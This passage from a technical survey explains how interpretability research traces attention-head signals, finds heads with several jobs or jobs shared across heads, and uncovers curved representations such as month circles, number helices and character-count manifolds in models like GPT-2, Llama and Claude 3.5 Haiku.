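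A head in the smallest GPT-2 has 64 such terms. Franco and Crovella found that a few large positive ones usually account for the score. They find the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less and treat it as noise. If the terms are 3, 1.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.5, the last four add up to −0.2 and count as noise, which leaves 3 and 1.5. They typically kept 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. The rule itself lowers these counts, because negative terms cancel positive ones that might also matter.

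The remaining directions let Franco and Crovella trace the score back to earlier heads. Each head's output is part of the sum in the residual stream, so they can measure how much it contributed along those directions at each of the two positions. They call the content along those directions a signal. They tested the method on the task that Wang and colleagues studied, in which GPT-2 has to choose the right one of two names, and found that the traced paths generally affected the model's performance.

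The method finds meaningful signals only if the SVD directions line up with features. This is a strong assumption, because SVD directions are always perpendicular, while features in superposition overlap. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proves that alignment occurs under certain conditions and reports that predictions that follow from alignment held in tests on GPT-2 and Pythia. Several features can align at once only if they are nearly perpendicular to each other.

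#### From ACC to ACC++

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) developed the idea into a method called ACC, which looks for a small set of components and directions without which a head would not have attended to a given token. To make the calculation linear, ACC replaces the softmax with "relative attention", which is a position's score minus the average score of the others. The first position has a relative attention of 3 whether the scores are 5, 4 and 0 or 5, 2 and 2, but its attention weight is 73% in the first case and 91% in the second. ACC can therefore misjudge how much a signal matters when one other position also has a high score.

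Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, correct this in ACC++, which works with the attention weight itself. It has four steps:

- choose a head and the two tokens between which it attends;
- split the hidden vector into the outputs of the embedding and all earlier heads and MLPs;
- split each output along the SVD directions, so that every component and direction together form a candidate signal;
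- rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold.

The method makes these removals separately on the query and key sides, then repeats the process for the earlier heads it finds. It needs only one ordinary run of the model. For models that rotate queries and keys, ACC++ moves the rotation into the hidden vectors, so each head still needs only one SVD. The result is exact if the query and key matrices meet a mild condition, but the transformed vectors still depend on position.

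On the name task, ACC++ produced much smaller graphs than ACC. The graphs' nodes are the model's components, and the edges are the signals between them.

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

A smaller graph is easier to read, but it may be incomplete. ACC++ stops once it has removed enough signals to bring the attention weight below the threshold, so the graph may leave out other signals that supported the attention. The threshold comes from a rule of thumb.

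#### What the signals represent

To label a signal, Franco and colleagues collected texts in which it was strong and had a language model describe what the texts had in common. They then used a language model to judge whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The test is easy to pass, because a vague or partly wrong description can fit the selected texts better than random ones. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive but not conclusive.

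The labels help explain how one of GPT-2's name movers finds the answer in different sentences. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is "Kelly". Four earlier heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and another head writes the same signal at the final "to". These signals match, so the name mover attends to "Kelly". When the right answer is the first name in the pair, this signal can't identify it, and the name mover responds to more general cues about parallel structure.

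This agrees with the earlier SAE study, which used a different method to identify directions and found that GPT-2 relies on whether the repeated name comes before or after "and". The result also shows why the Llama experiment with multiple-choice questions can't settle which information the heads use, since the same head can respond to different signals in different prompts.

Which differences between prompts change the signals depends on the model. GPT-2's graphs fell into two clear groups by the order of the names, while Pythia's formed smaller groups by wording. mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components for the name task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar graphs, and the distance between graphs correlated at 0.88 with the languages' genetic distance. However,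 four languages give only six pairs, and English is the only non-Romance language among them, so its difference from the other three could produce much of this correlation.

ACC++ also can't trace a signal back through an MLP. If an MLP writes the signal that makes a head attend to "Kelly", the graph shows the MLP but not the earlier components that caused it to write that signal.

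## Heads with several jobs and jobs shared between heads

Labels such as "name mover" and "induction head" imply that each head does one thing and that no job is divided among several heads. Researchers usually find such heads through a narrow task, like completing a sentence with the right name. This shows what a head does on that task, but not what it does on other text.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool for checking this. For any head, the tool displays passages of ordinary text in which the head attends most strongly. It can also break down the head's attention scores and output into features. Luger and colleagues tried the tool on four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

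### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The rhyming head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matches words loosely, but its OV circuit copies the line break as in ordinary induction, which makes another line break more likely. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, pairs such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. The usual induction score misses these looser matches because it counts only identical tokens. They are more common in the middle layers than in the early ones.

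Anthropic researchers already knew the second head from a study of how Haiku keeps track of the width of a line. In ordinary text, it attends in three situations:

- from a line break to an earlier line break, which is the job they already knew about;
- from the end of a year to its start, because the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776";
- from the end of a long word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret".

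Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs with PCA, and the three situations formed separate clusters in each plot. They treat such plots only as a source of hypotheses, but here the tokens themselves support the same conclusion, and few examples fell outside the three groups. The head therefore seems to be polysemantic, meaning it does several unrelated things.

Even a simple job can have limits that examples don't reveal. The features involved in the head's attention to years suggested that it would work for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only to years up to 1986.

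Kamath and colleagues had found the third head selecting the right option in multiple-choice questions. The passages in which it attended most strongly included a function for classifying sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. The PCA plots showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters. In each case that Luger and colleagues examined, a key feature marked some content as relevant, a query feature indicated that the model was about to produce that content, and the OV circuit copied it.

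The features differed from case to case, so the head could have either many similar jobs or one broad job. To find out which, the researchers multiplied feature directions by the head's key matrix. Features that marked different kinds of relevant content were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream but close together in the head's keys. When the researchers did the same for the line-width head, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

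The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad job, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what it is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and cannot yet describe the job precisely enough to test the description on new text. "Relevant content" is vague enough to fit almost any passage in which a head copies something.

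### The head that attends to the odd one out

The fourth head attends mostly between place names, with some people and sports teams. From "Madrid", it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. To test this pattern, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, though one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a city at random.

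The geometry of the head's queries and keys explains this result. The researchers computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the average query and the average key to remove what all countries or all cities had in common. The mean cosine between a country's query and the keys of its own cities was −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities in other countries. In the residual stream, before the query and key matrices are applied, the mean cosine between countries and their own cities was +0.17, so the head turns a positive relation into a negative one.

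The head can therefore pick out the foreign city without having any feature for "foreign", by lowering the scores of the matching cities. Suppose the four matching cities each have a score of −2 and the foreign one a score of 0. If we ignore the other words, softmax gives the foreign city 65% of the attention and each of the others about 9%.

In ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. One passage about a trip to Zambia mentioned Ivory Coast, and the head attended from "Ivory" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, although "a" has no obvious connection with any country. The largest contribution to the attention score came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written the Zambian features at "a".

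When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10. The median over the other 51 African countries was 0.27. A matching country suppresses attention here too, but attention from most non-matching countries was also far lower than from Ivory Coast, so the mismatch only partly explains the result.

The passage also shows that mixing information between positions can affect where a head attends, not just what it retrieves. Someone looking only at the attention map would see a strong link between "Ivory" and "a" but could not explain it from the two words.

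### How many heads have several jobs?

Luger and colleagues conclude that what a head does on a narrow task rarely matches what it does across all text. The line-width head had unrelated jobs, and the answer-selection head seems to have a broader job than the original task suggested. But four heads, chosen because they were interesting, can't show how common such mismatches are.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected every head in the smallest GPT-2 in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, where they also discovered the role of "and" in the name task. They joined each layer's head outputs end to end, before the output matrix, and trained an SAE on the result. Each feature's direction then has one section per head, and the length of a section, as a share of the total, estimates how much of that feature the head writes.

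They looked at the ten features with the highest shares for each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. The estimate depends on which features a person recognises as related. Haiku's answer-selection head might fail the same test, because its features look unrelated until one multiplies them by the key matrix.

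SAE features written by head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and helps complete web addresses. Kissane and colleagues confirmed this without SAEs by building a set of prompts for each task and ablating each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

Conversely, they found that two heads that seemed to have the same job, induction heads 5.1 and 5.5, behave differently. On random repeated text, head 5.5 gave about 0.7 of its attention to the predicted token even when only one preceding token matched. Head 5.1 gave that token less than 0.3 with one matching token, but more than 0.7 with longer matches. When the researchers replaced a token in real text so that only one preceding token matched instead of at least two, head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to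 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

### Several jobs without superposition

A polysemantic neuron (a single unit in an MLP) is a sign of superposition, but a polysemantic head isn't necessarily one. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. Suppose a neuron responds to both years and line breaks and adds (1, 0) in either case. Later layers can distinguish the two only if other neurons also respond and resolve the ambiguity. The two meanings then depend on overlapping combinations of neurons, which is superposition.

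A head's output can vary in as many directions as its values have coordinates. For example, a head can add (1, 0) when it attends to the start of a year and (0, 1) when it attends to a line break. A later layer can then detect the start of a year by reading the first coordinate, without using other heads. Luger and colleagues point out that heads can therefore be polysemantic with or without superposition, and they have not determined which is true of the line-width head.

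If one head does several jobs on its own, a researcher could in principle split it into simpler heads that together reproduce its output. But if other heads contribute to the same jobs, splitting that head alone would produce heads that do only part of each job.

### Jobs shared between heads

Researchers use the term "attention superposition" for a job that several heads carry out together and none carries out alone. For example, a head that helps predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also favours "keep … in bay", and a second head can correct this bug. Suppose the first head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" and raises the logit of "bay" by 1. The second attends to "keep" only from "in", raises "mind" by 1 and lowers "bay" by 1. Together they favour "in mind" and "at bay", but the first head looks faulty on its own because it also favours "in bay".

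With only two phrases, the model could give each phrase its own head, but it can't do this when more phrases share a word than there are heads. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that Anthropic researchers set up an artificial task this way to encourage superposition. Such a task shows how heads could share jobs, but not whether heads in real language models do.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues studied a real model with multitoken transcoders in *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic report from April 2025. A multitoken transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce an attention layer's output with a small number of active features. Each feature has a fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns, which determines how the feature's activation moves between positions. They trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, then trained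 others in which each feature could use only one head.

The restricted transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Their features were also harder to interpret and more often linked apparently unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues call this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

Heads that duplicate each other's work could produce part of the same result. If three induction heads all copy the same name, an unrestricted transcoder can represent this with one feature, while a restricted one may need three, even though each head could be understandable on its own. Unrestricted features can also subtract one attention pattern from another, which gives them more freedom whatever the model does.

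Jermyn and colleagues also reported that jobs are shared across layers. They trained one SAE on the value vectors of two layers, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. But both layers compute their values from the residual stream, which carries much of the same information from one layer to the next. So a joint SAE would use one feature where separate SAEs would use two, even if the heads in the two layers used that feature for different purposes.

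In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspect some jobs are spread across heads but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Jermyn co-wrote both reports. They don't contradict each other, because the transcoders provide indirect evidence about many features at once, while Luger and colleagues want one specific behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several heads are considered together.

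In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) study a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces, only a few of which the model needs for any given input. A piece of the query matrix can affect all the heads in a layer. In one layer, a single head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but other heads also attend to that token. Removing one query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

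The heads' OV circuits seem to read largely different information from the residual stream, so sharing the job may let the layer copy more from the previous token than one head could. Most of the heads in this small model, including the main previous-token head, also direct attention to punctuation and line breaks, using the same query piece with a different key piece.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't call this superposition, because they reserve the term for layers that spread computations over a smaller number of heads. It probably doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard either, since one can see each head's attention to recent tokens by looking at that head alone.

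### Splitting attention into simpler units

If heads are the wrong units of analysis, researchers need better ones. Kissane and colleagues looked for them by training sparse autoencoders on the heads' outputs. They sampled 30 features from each layer of GPT-2 and judged about 80% interpretable. The method doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did, and the heads that contribute to a given feature can vary from prompt to prompt.

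Multitoken transcoders link a feature at its source position to its effect at the receiving position. For example, Jermyn and colleagues found a feature that attends to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. The transcoder takes the original attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the heads attend to the 2s.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which replaces an attention layer with thousands of new heads that compute their own attention patterns and are trained to reproduce the original layer's output. Each new head writes in only one direction, and only a few are active at each position. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 new heads replace the 12 in each layer, and 64 are active at a time.

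In Llama 3.1 8B, three of the new heads attend to the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, so the heads identify the number only in combination.

He and colleagues also used Lorsa to estimate how often heads share jobs, by counting how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of each new head's output in Pythia. About half of the new heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. Elsewhere, they report that only about 25% are spread over several heads, which would match these counts if it excluded those shared by two. Some of this sharing is duplication. For example, one new head that predicts repetitions of "you" comes almost equally from two original heads, both of them induction heads.

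| Method | What it learns | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | Features in the heads' combined output | Why the heads attended where they did, and what the feature was at the source position |
| Multitoken transcoder | Features at the source, their effects at the destination, and the mixture of heads that connects them | Why the original heads attended where they did |
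| Lorsa | New heads with their own attention patterns, each writing in one direction | Which features in a shared QK circuit matter for each new head |

Lorsa's new heads are not fully independent. In Pythia, each group of 64 shares one QK circuit, which is as complex as an original head's. Performance dropped sharply when He and colleagues made the queries and keys smaller than in the original model. Most of the new heads also never become active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to starting weights that ignore the low-dimensional space that attention outputs lie in. It also reports that better starting weights greatly reduce the problem.

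All three methods let each unit write in only one direction. This works well for a head with several unrelated jobs, because each job can become a separate unit. It works less well for induction, because an induction head can copy almost any token, and these methods divide that one job into a unit for "you", another for "board" and so on. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of such features. Luger and colleagues think that induction may be easier to understand as a single job that uses many directions, and that the answer-selection head may be another such case.

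## Curved structures in embedding space and how attention uses them

A single direction works well for a property that is present or absent, or that runs from less to more, but badly for the days of the week. Spacing the days evenly along a line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. On a circle, each day is next to the days before and after it, and moving forward one day is always the same rotation, 360°/7 or about 51.4°. With Monday at 0°, Saturday is at 257.1°. Adding four days gives 462.9°, which is the same as 102.9°, the position of Wednesday.

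A circle takes up two dimensions, and other curves can take up more. Researchers use the term "manifold" for a curve or curved surface on which a set of vectors lies.

### Circles for days and months

A two-dimensional picture might only combine two unrelated features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two groups that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent, while features for different dog breeds don't occur together. A circle fits neither description. If its radius is 1 and the horizontal coordinate is 0, the vertical one can only be 1 or −1, so knowing one coordinate narrows down the other, however the axes are rotated.

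Engels and colleagues searched for such features with SAEs. Two SAE units could cover a circle only if both were active for most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE therefore tends to learn many units with similar directions, each for a short stretch of the circle. They grouped units by cosine similarity and rebuilt the hidden vectors from one group at a time. This produced weekdays, months and years of the 20th century in circular order in GPT-2, and weekdays and months in Mistral 7B.

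Engels and colleagues then intervened on the circles while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions that involve adding days or months, and concluded that the models compute with these circles. Feucht and others have since argued, in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, so a circle that affects the answer may not be the whole mechanism.

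These results contradict the claim that every feature is a single direction, but they fit a looser version of the linear representation hypothesis. A circle lies in a plane within embedding space, and a linear probe can recover both coordinates of a point on it.

### Addition on a helix

Numbers have no natural end point at which to close a circle, but their digits repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. When they applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves, to the hidden vectors of the numbers from 0 to 360, strong waves appeared with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The direction of greatest variation was also roughly a straight line for numbers up to 99. They combined the two in a generalised helix:

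B(*a*) = (*a*, cos(2π*a*/T), sin(2π*a*/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

One matrix, the same for every number, maps these nine values to a prediction of the hidden vector.

Numbers represented as angles on a circle can be added by adding the angles. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 252° and 35 is at 180°. Their sum is 432°, or 72°, which is the position of numbers ending in 2. On the circle with period 100, 27 is at 97.2° and 35 is at 126°. These add up to 223.2°, the position of 62. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add numbers in this way and call it the "Clock" algorithm, a name taken from earlier work on small networks.

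They tested the helix with a form of activation patching. They ran the model on a problem with a different first number, inserted the helix's prediction for *a* at that number's position, and measured how much the logit of the answer that would be correct for *a* rose. The table compares this with inserting other vectors, each at its best layer in GPT-J.

| Inserted vector | *a* + *b* | *a* − 23 | *a* × 1.5 | *a* ÷ 5, rounded down |
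|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hidden vector | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 | 5.48 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 | 4.55 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 | 5.24 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 | 4.55 |

The first nine principal components capture the most variance possible in nine dimensions, so a helix that outperforms them on addition and subtraction must preserve something the model uses. The helix does worse than they do on multiplication and division, which suggests that the vectors also contain structure it leaves out.

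In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into logits. Twenty of the 448 heads account for 84% of the effect of all the heads. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for the sum in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and regard it as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because any method that computes the right sum could produce the same helix. Nikankin and others, for example, argued in 2024 that models do arithmetic with a collection of neuron-level rules of thumb.

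### Counting the characters in a line

The heads in the addition example mainly carry numbers to the MLPs. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that do part of the calculation themselves by comparing two curves.

"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which is common in source code, emails and court rulings. In one prompt, the lines have a limit of 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop. Haiku assigns a probability of 0.79 to a line break. To predict the break, it has to count the characters so far in the line, infer the limit from earlier lines, subtract, and compare the result with the length of a word it has not yet written. Its input does not include the number of characters in each token.

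The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Despite this close linear fit, the model's features appeared to represent the count in overlapping ranges rather than along a single direction. Ten features each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider towards the end of the line. For most counts, two features were active at once.

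Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 hidden vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. Six dimensions held 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve within them. The ten features mark points along this curve, and mixtures of neighbouring features represent the positions in between.

The curve is a compromise between placing all the counts along one direction and giving each its own dimension. If all 150 counts lay along one direction, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the highest counts would need very long vectors, and normalisation would remove the extra length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. In six dimensions, the curve has to bend repeatedly, so the cosine between two counts falls below zero as the gap between them grows, then rises above it again. The researchers found the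 same pattern when they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled by the rest.

Attention builds most of the curve. A later version of the paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), reports that attention outputs affect the count four times as much as MLPs do. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

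Each of these heads attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head switches after about four tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so while this head attends to the line break, its output favours a character count of about 16. After the switch it favours higher counts, with a correction for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The output of each head in the first layer lies nearly along a straight line, but the heads switch at different points, so the sum of their outputs is a curve.

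Gurnee and colleagues call the line break an attention sink for these heads. Sinks usually indicate that a head is idle, but here the attention weight on the sink carries information about how long the line is.

### Comparing two curves with attention

Haiku represents the width of a finished line on a second curve, at the line break that ends the line. "Boundary heads" compare the two curves to compute how close the current line is to its limit.

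A simplified version with a circle shows how. Let a count of *i* characters lie at an angle of 2*i* degrees, and a width of *k* characters at 2*k* degrees. If both vectors have length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, cos(2(*k* − *i*)°). This is largest when *i* = *k*, when the line is already full. If the head rotates the count by 10°, the dot product is largest when *i* = *k* − 5, five characters before the end. The same rotation gives this five-character offset for every width.

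A single direction could not do this, because the dot product would be proportional to *i* × *k*, the character count times the line width. For a count of 45, that product is 2,250 in a 50-character line and 2,700 in a 60-character line, so the score would be higher for the line with more room left.

The actual heads behave like the circle. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* compares the directions of probes trained for each count and each width. In the residual stream, each count matched the equal width best, but the highest cosine was only about 0.25. After one boundary head's query and key matrices were applied, the highest cosines were close to 1, and each count best matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

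A single boundary head can't distinguish all distances from the end of the line. The first head that the researchers examined gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Two others in the same layer use different rotations, so their attention peaks at different distances. Each head's output varies almost entirely along one direction, but the sum of the three outputs traces a two-dimensional curve that separates all the distances.

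Neither method would have been enough on its own here. An attention map shows a head attending to a line break, but the head could easily be mistaken for one doing nothing useful. A plot of the hidden vectors shows two curves, but not that any part of the model compares them. The head's query and key matrices connect these observations and explain why its attention weight rises as the line fills up.

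Late in the model, Haiku combines the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word. Its average representations of these two numbers vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so both can still be read from their sum, and a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary distinguished places with a line break from places without one with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers attribute the errors partly to the simple three-dimensional classifier and partly to Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

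### Removing and replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the count curve by zeroing out the hidden vectors' components along the curve's main dimensions in an early layer. The model's loss rose substantially only when the next token was a line break. Removing the main dimensions of the characters-left curve had the same selective effect.

They compared the first ablation with removing the same number of random dimensions, a baseline that is as weak here as it was for Lee and colleagues' key swaps. The selectivity is better evidence, because general damage to the model would also have raised the loss on ordinary words.

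They also replaced the count instead of deleting it. In three early layers, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for another count at the last two tokens of the "aluminum" prompt. Changing only the six dimensions that contain the curve was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Replacing the number of characters left in the line had a similar effect.

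The researchers also predicted that they could mislead the model by changing only the prompt. On other kinds of text, some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks positions in a common format for code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length, these heads attended to it as well as to the earlier line break, and Haiku no longer favoured a line break.

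Any odd insertion might disrupt a prediction, so 180 pairs of characters were tested. Most made a line break somewhat less probable but left it as the top prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more.

This is one of the most complete accounts of a behaviour in a large model, but the researchers don't know how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles next words that consist of several tokens. They also failed when they began with only probes and patching, because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They could look for curves only after SAE-like features had led them to the count and the width.

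T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the set-up on open models and also finds features that respond to a limited range of positions. It notes that automatically generated labels often miss how these features contribute to counting. The paper reports that larger models were not always better at placing line breaks.

### Where the shapes come from

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle of months to how often words occur near each other. Their derivation starts with word2vec and similar programs, which learn from nothing else. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two such embeddings approximates

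M(*i*, *j*) ≈ log( P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*) P(*j*)) )

where P(*i*, *j*) is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur close together. M is zero if they do so only as often as chance would predict.

The key assumption is a symmetry: for two months, M depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and March then have the same value as June and August. Each row of the table of months is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are always sine and cosine waves. PCA on the months' embeddings therefore gives coordinates of the form

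(*a*₁ cos θ, *a*₁ sin θ, *a*₂ cos 2θ, *a*₂ sin 2θ, …)

where θ is the month's angle in the year. The first two coordinates form a circle. If M falls off exponentially with distance, as it roughly does in real text, the sizes *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on shrink, so the faster waves add only ripples.

Four seasons make a small example. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors have exactly those dot products, up to rounding:

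| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Winter | (0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| Spring | (0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| Summer | (0.71, −0.71, 0) |
| Autumn | (0.71, 0, −0.71) |

The first coordinate is a shared offset, and the other two place the seasons evenly around a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so by the same reasoning they form an open, rippled curve.

The months can form a circle even without data on which months occur together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every month–month entry from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words in English Wikipedia, as if no two months had ever occurred together. The 1,000-dimensional embeddings computed from the rest still placed the months in a circle in the right order, though the researchers left "May" out of the plot.

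The information survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". A few highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Likewise, in the proof, the seasonal pattern's share of the table grows with the number of seasonal words, while the deleted block stays at 12 × 12 entries.

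The proofs apply to word embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes inside large language models. Models can also use context to refine the shapes. When a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer. The co-occurrence account doesn't directly cover Haiku's character counts, which are not words and so have no co-occurrence statistics of their own. The need to separate many values in few dimensions seems to explain their geometry better.

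### Moving along the curve

If a concept lies on a curve, steering in a straight line can move the representation off it. On the circle of weekdays, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 times the radius from the centre, so it is not much closer to one day than to another.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight lines with curves in Llama 3.1 8B. For questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", they averaged the layer 28 hidden vectors for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, then measured how well distances between hidden vectors predicted distances along the output curve. The table gives the correlations.

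| Task | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They then moved the hidden vector from one answer to another in 50 steps. The model's answer passed through the days in between when the vector followed the curve. When it followed the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days and sometimes went to unrelated tokens.

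Part of this follows from the method, since a curve drawn through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday has to pass through both. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, where hidden vectors and outputs should correspond closely. The reverse experiment is more convincing. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for changes to the hidden vectors that would make the outputs move naturally from one answer to the next, and the paths they found followed the curve.

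Straight-line steering can also have unintended effects. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with about the same average and spread. The hidden vectors for different averages lay along a curve. When the researchers moved the vectors halfway along a straight line from those for an average of 300 to those for 700, the predictions centred on 500, but their spread became much too large. Moving along the curve kept the spread closer to its original value.

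Before steering along a curve, one has to find it. Clustering SAE features can do this without labels, but it depends on the SAE. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) presents the Manifold Probe, a method for labelled data. An ordinary linear probe predicts a given quantity, such as a song's release year. The Manifold Probe also searches for smooth functions of the year that a linear probe can predict well, such as one that is high only in the 1970s. It then estimates a direction for each function, and together these directions trace out the curve.

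Modell applied it to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the United States, with half of each set kept for testing. The functions of time roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and the functions of location separated many states. Some of these functions were easier to predict than the year or the coordinates. Steering along the time curve influenced the release year the model gave for a work.

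### Does PCA create the curves?

Most of these curves first appeared in PCA plots, and Shinn warned in 2023 that PCA turns any smooth sequence into waves and arcs. For example, a sequence of 100 vectors could start at zero, with each new vector adding a step of length 1 perpendicular to all earlier steps. This path never turns back towards its start, but its first PCA coordinate is half a cosine wave and its second is a full one. The two coordinates explain 61% and 15% of the variance, and plotting them against each other gives a smooth arc.

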